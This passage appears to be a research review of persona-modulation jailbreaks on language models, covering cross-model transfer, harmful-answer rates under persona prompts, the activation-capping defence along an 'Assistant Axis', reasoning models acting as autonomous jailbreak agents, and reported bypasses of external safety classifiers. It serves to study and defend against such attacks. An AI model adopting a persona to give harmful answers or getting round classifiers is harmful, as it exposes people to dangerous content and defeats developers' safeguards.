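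This claim is about the weakness that will remain after developers have done their best. The researchers still hoped, at the end of their discussion, that developers would make models robust to persona modulation. The rival view is that the weakness is a flaw in training that developers had not yet worked hard enough to fix.

The prompts GPT-4 wrote also worked on the other two models, which is some evidence for the researchers' view. An earlier attack, which searched for effective character strings and made the news in July 2023, had transferred much less evenly. Its inventors developed it on Vicuna, then succeeded 46.9% of the time against GPT-4 but only 2.1% against Claude 2. They suspected the difference arose because Vicuna had been trained partly on the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The persona prompts worked best on Claude 2, so they evidently did not depend on that kind of link between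 models.

But a weakness shared by three models is not necessarily inherent. If all three developers had mainly trained their models to refuse plainly worded requests, the models would all be weak against personas until somebody trained them differently.

Tagade had a more specific explanation, which DailyAI quoted. He suggested that forcing a model to be a good persona also gives it an implicit understanding of what a bad one is, and that an attacker can then easily evoke the bad one. He said nobody had established this academically, though his own experiments seemed to support it. If he is right, safety training itself gives attackers part of what they need, and more of the same training might not help.

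### The persona prompts on newer models

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tested persona jailbreaks on three models released after the 2023 study: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and questions from a dataset they credit to Shah and colleagues. Depending on the model, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the questions without a persona.

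It is not clear how this dataset relates to the one from 2023. Shah and colleagues withheld their prompts, and Lu and colleagues refer readers to the 2023 paper in their appendix without explaining how they obtained the data. Lu and colleagues count 44 categories of harm, while the 2023 paper lists 43. The extra category may be hate speech, which they give as an example but which is not on the 2023 list. One of their experiments used 440 different questions, compared with 43 in the published 2023 experiment, so they were probably working with a larger or later version of the dataset.

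The rates therefore can't be compared directly with the 2023 results, and they don't show that models had become more vulnerable. Lu and colleagues also used a different language model as the judge, DeepSeek-V3, which agreed with a human grader on 91.6% of 200 sampled answers. They instructed it to consider whether a person could actually use the information, a stricter test than the one GPT-4 applied in 2023.

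Persona prompts still worked very well on some newer models, but the results don't show that those models' developers had tried to stop them and failed.

### How activation capping works

Lu and colleagues then tried a defence that acts on the model's internal state. As a model writes, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers treat each list as a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

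To locate the normal assistant in this space, the researchers began with 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They wrote five instructions for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each instruction, which produced 1,200 answers per role. They discarded the answers that another model judged to be out of character, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role.

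They also put the same questions to the model as its ordinary self, with either no instruction or a bland one, and averaged those activations. They then subtracted the average for the fully adopted roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. This gave them a direction pointing away from role-play and towards the assistant, which they call the Assistant Axis.

A separate analysis found that the main direction along which the roles differed was much the same in all three models. Evaluators and consultants were towards the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were towards the other. When the researchers pushed the models' activations towards the assistant's end, harmful answers became much less common. The models mostly still discussed the question, but harmlessly.

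Pushing all the time could damage a model's other abilities, as Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, points out in its summary of the study. Activation capping intervenes only when the model has moved too far from the assistant. It applies this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along that axis. The threshold τ is the lowest value the researchers allow. If ⟨h, v⟩ is above τ, the minimum is zero and h does not change. If ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

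As an example in two dimensions instead of thousands, let v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (1, 3) and τ = 5. Then ⟨h, v⟩ = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, which is 2 below the threshold. The minimum is therefore −2, so the rule adds 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and h becomes (2.2, 4.6). Its value along the axis is now 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 4.6 = 5, which meets the threshold. The part of h at right angles to the axis doesn't change, so any information it carries about the subject or the wording is preserved.

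The researchers set τ by measuring 912,000 samples of the models answering as themselves or in a role. They tried several thresholds and got the best balance between safety and ability at the 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the samples fell below. They applied the rule to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network.

### What capping leaves

With the best settings, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, though Anthropic summarized the reduction as "roughly 50%". The models scored no worse on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers do not report a capping result for Gemma.

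Many harmful answers remained. Without capping, the three models' rates ran from 65.3% to 88.5%, and a 60% cut would bring rates in that range down to between 26% and 35%, still far above the models' rates without a persona. The 60% figure may also overstate how well capping works, because the researchers tried many settings and report the one that did best on these jailbreaks. The prompts were not written to get around capping, so an attacker who adapted to it might succeed more often.

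Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mid-sized models with published parameters, none of them at the frontier or trained to reason at length. They needed published parameters because capping requires access to a model's internal state. A company could apply capping to a chatbot it runs on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

None of the four tests measured how well a capped model plays harmless characters, the ability capping seems most likely to damage. The axis separates the assistant from other characters, whether good or bad. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gives more harmful answers. A novelist writing a villain's dialogue might therefore trigger the same correction as an attacker.

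One conversation suggests that capping may only modestly limit role-playing. The researchers told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and without capping it gave unethical advice. With capping, it still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested lawful alternatives. If this holds more widely, developers can remove much of the danger even if Pour is right that role-playing is central to these models, but a single example is weak evidence that it does.

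### Where the bad characters come from

Two other studies bear on Tagade's conjecture. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a pattern of internal activity that seemed connected with personas. The researchers measured it on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. When a persona jailbreak and an ordinary instruction were picked at random, the pattern was stronger for the jailbreak 96% of the time. It was also stronger for persona jailbreaks than for other kinds of jailbreak 93% of the time, so it responds to personas in particular and not just to attempts at misuse.

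In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to have an evil character and then attacked them. Successful persona jailbreaks strongly activated the internal direction for that character, while direct malicious requests that failed hardly activated it.

Both results fit Tagade's idea that an attacker evokes a character the model already represents. But neither shows that training a good persona also put a bad one in the model, and in the 2026 study the researchers had put the bad one in themselves.

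Lu and colleagues found evidence that points to a different origin. They compared Gemma with the version from before Google trained it as an assistant, and the main differences between characters were nearly identical in the two. The model had apparently learned its characters from its original training text, which contains many villains. Assistant training then favoured one character without removing the others. The researchers write that it "only loosely tethers" the model to the assistant.

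This favours Pour's account over Tagade's. If the villains come from the training text, they will be present in any model trained on a wide range of text, and Shah was probably right that the risk will not fall to zero. But developers control the part of training that determines how firmly the model stays in the assistant role.

### Stronger models as attackers

Shah and colleagues had little evidence in 2023 for their other prediction, that more advanced models might enable greater exploits. They inferred it from GPT-3.5's failures in preliminary experiments, but they reported no success rate for GPT-3.5. They had also developed the attack while experimenting with GPT-4, so their starting prompt may have suited GPT-4 better for reasons that had little to do with its general ability.

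Later work supports the prediction at least in part. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reports that reasoning models got harmful answers from other AI models, whose resistance varied widely.

Shah also warned in Scientific American that the attacks might become more dangerous as the models under attack become more powerful. This could happen even if jailbreaks never improved, because what a jailbroken model can reveal or do is limited by its knowledge and abilities, and both have grown a great deal since 2023.

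A more capable model could also be easier to jailbreak with a persona, because it would play the character better. Vicuna was the smallest of the three models tested in 2023 and the least vulnerable. But with only three models, each from a different developer, nobody can separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

Broader evidence suggests that a model's general ability makes little difference to how well it resists attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a competition that AISI ran with the company Grey Swan AI, in which people attacked many models. The more capable models held up slightly better, but scores on a benchmark of general ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies credited the improvement in defences to targeted investment by the companies that develop the models. He had seen no evidence that it came mainly from smarter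 models recognising harmful requests and refusing to answer them, as some people had expected.

### How well current models resist

Much of that investment has gone into safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, which the company describes as separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), queries on some topics go to a weaker model instead. The safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, but they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

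A persona prompt may change how Fable answers, but the classifier is a separate system and does not depend on the model staying in character as the assistant. Anthropic sells the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to approved organisations under the name Mythos. It kept this arrangement for later versions, as its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explain. Evidently the company does not rely on the model's own character to prevent the worst misuse.

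External safeguards can fail too. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* recounts that the US government barred foreign citizens from using Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let it search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help with malicious work than other public models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

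That repair resembles the cycle of attack and patch that Shah and colleagues described in 2023. Blocking one known technique most of the time is little evidence that a model will block the next. There is also disagreement about what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker announced another jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

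The best evidence that developers can do much better comes from FAR.AI's tests, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks and two other leading models did not. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that all the weaknesses were of known types that already have defences, and that the strongest safeguards followed more than a year of steady investment. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks in general can't be fixed.

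It is weaker evidence that anyone has solved the problem. FAR.AI used an automated toolkit, held back some attacks and warns that a skilled attacker would find more. AISI's experts found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system they tested up to the end of 2025. Davies expected attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences did, and thought the field was "a long way from cracking it".

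The strongest defences also cover only some subjects. Davies says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. FAR.AI's tests leave out prejudice and disinformation, the subjects on which persona modulation worked best in 2023.
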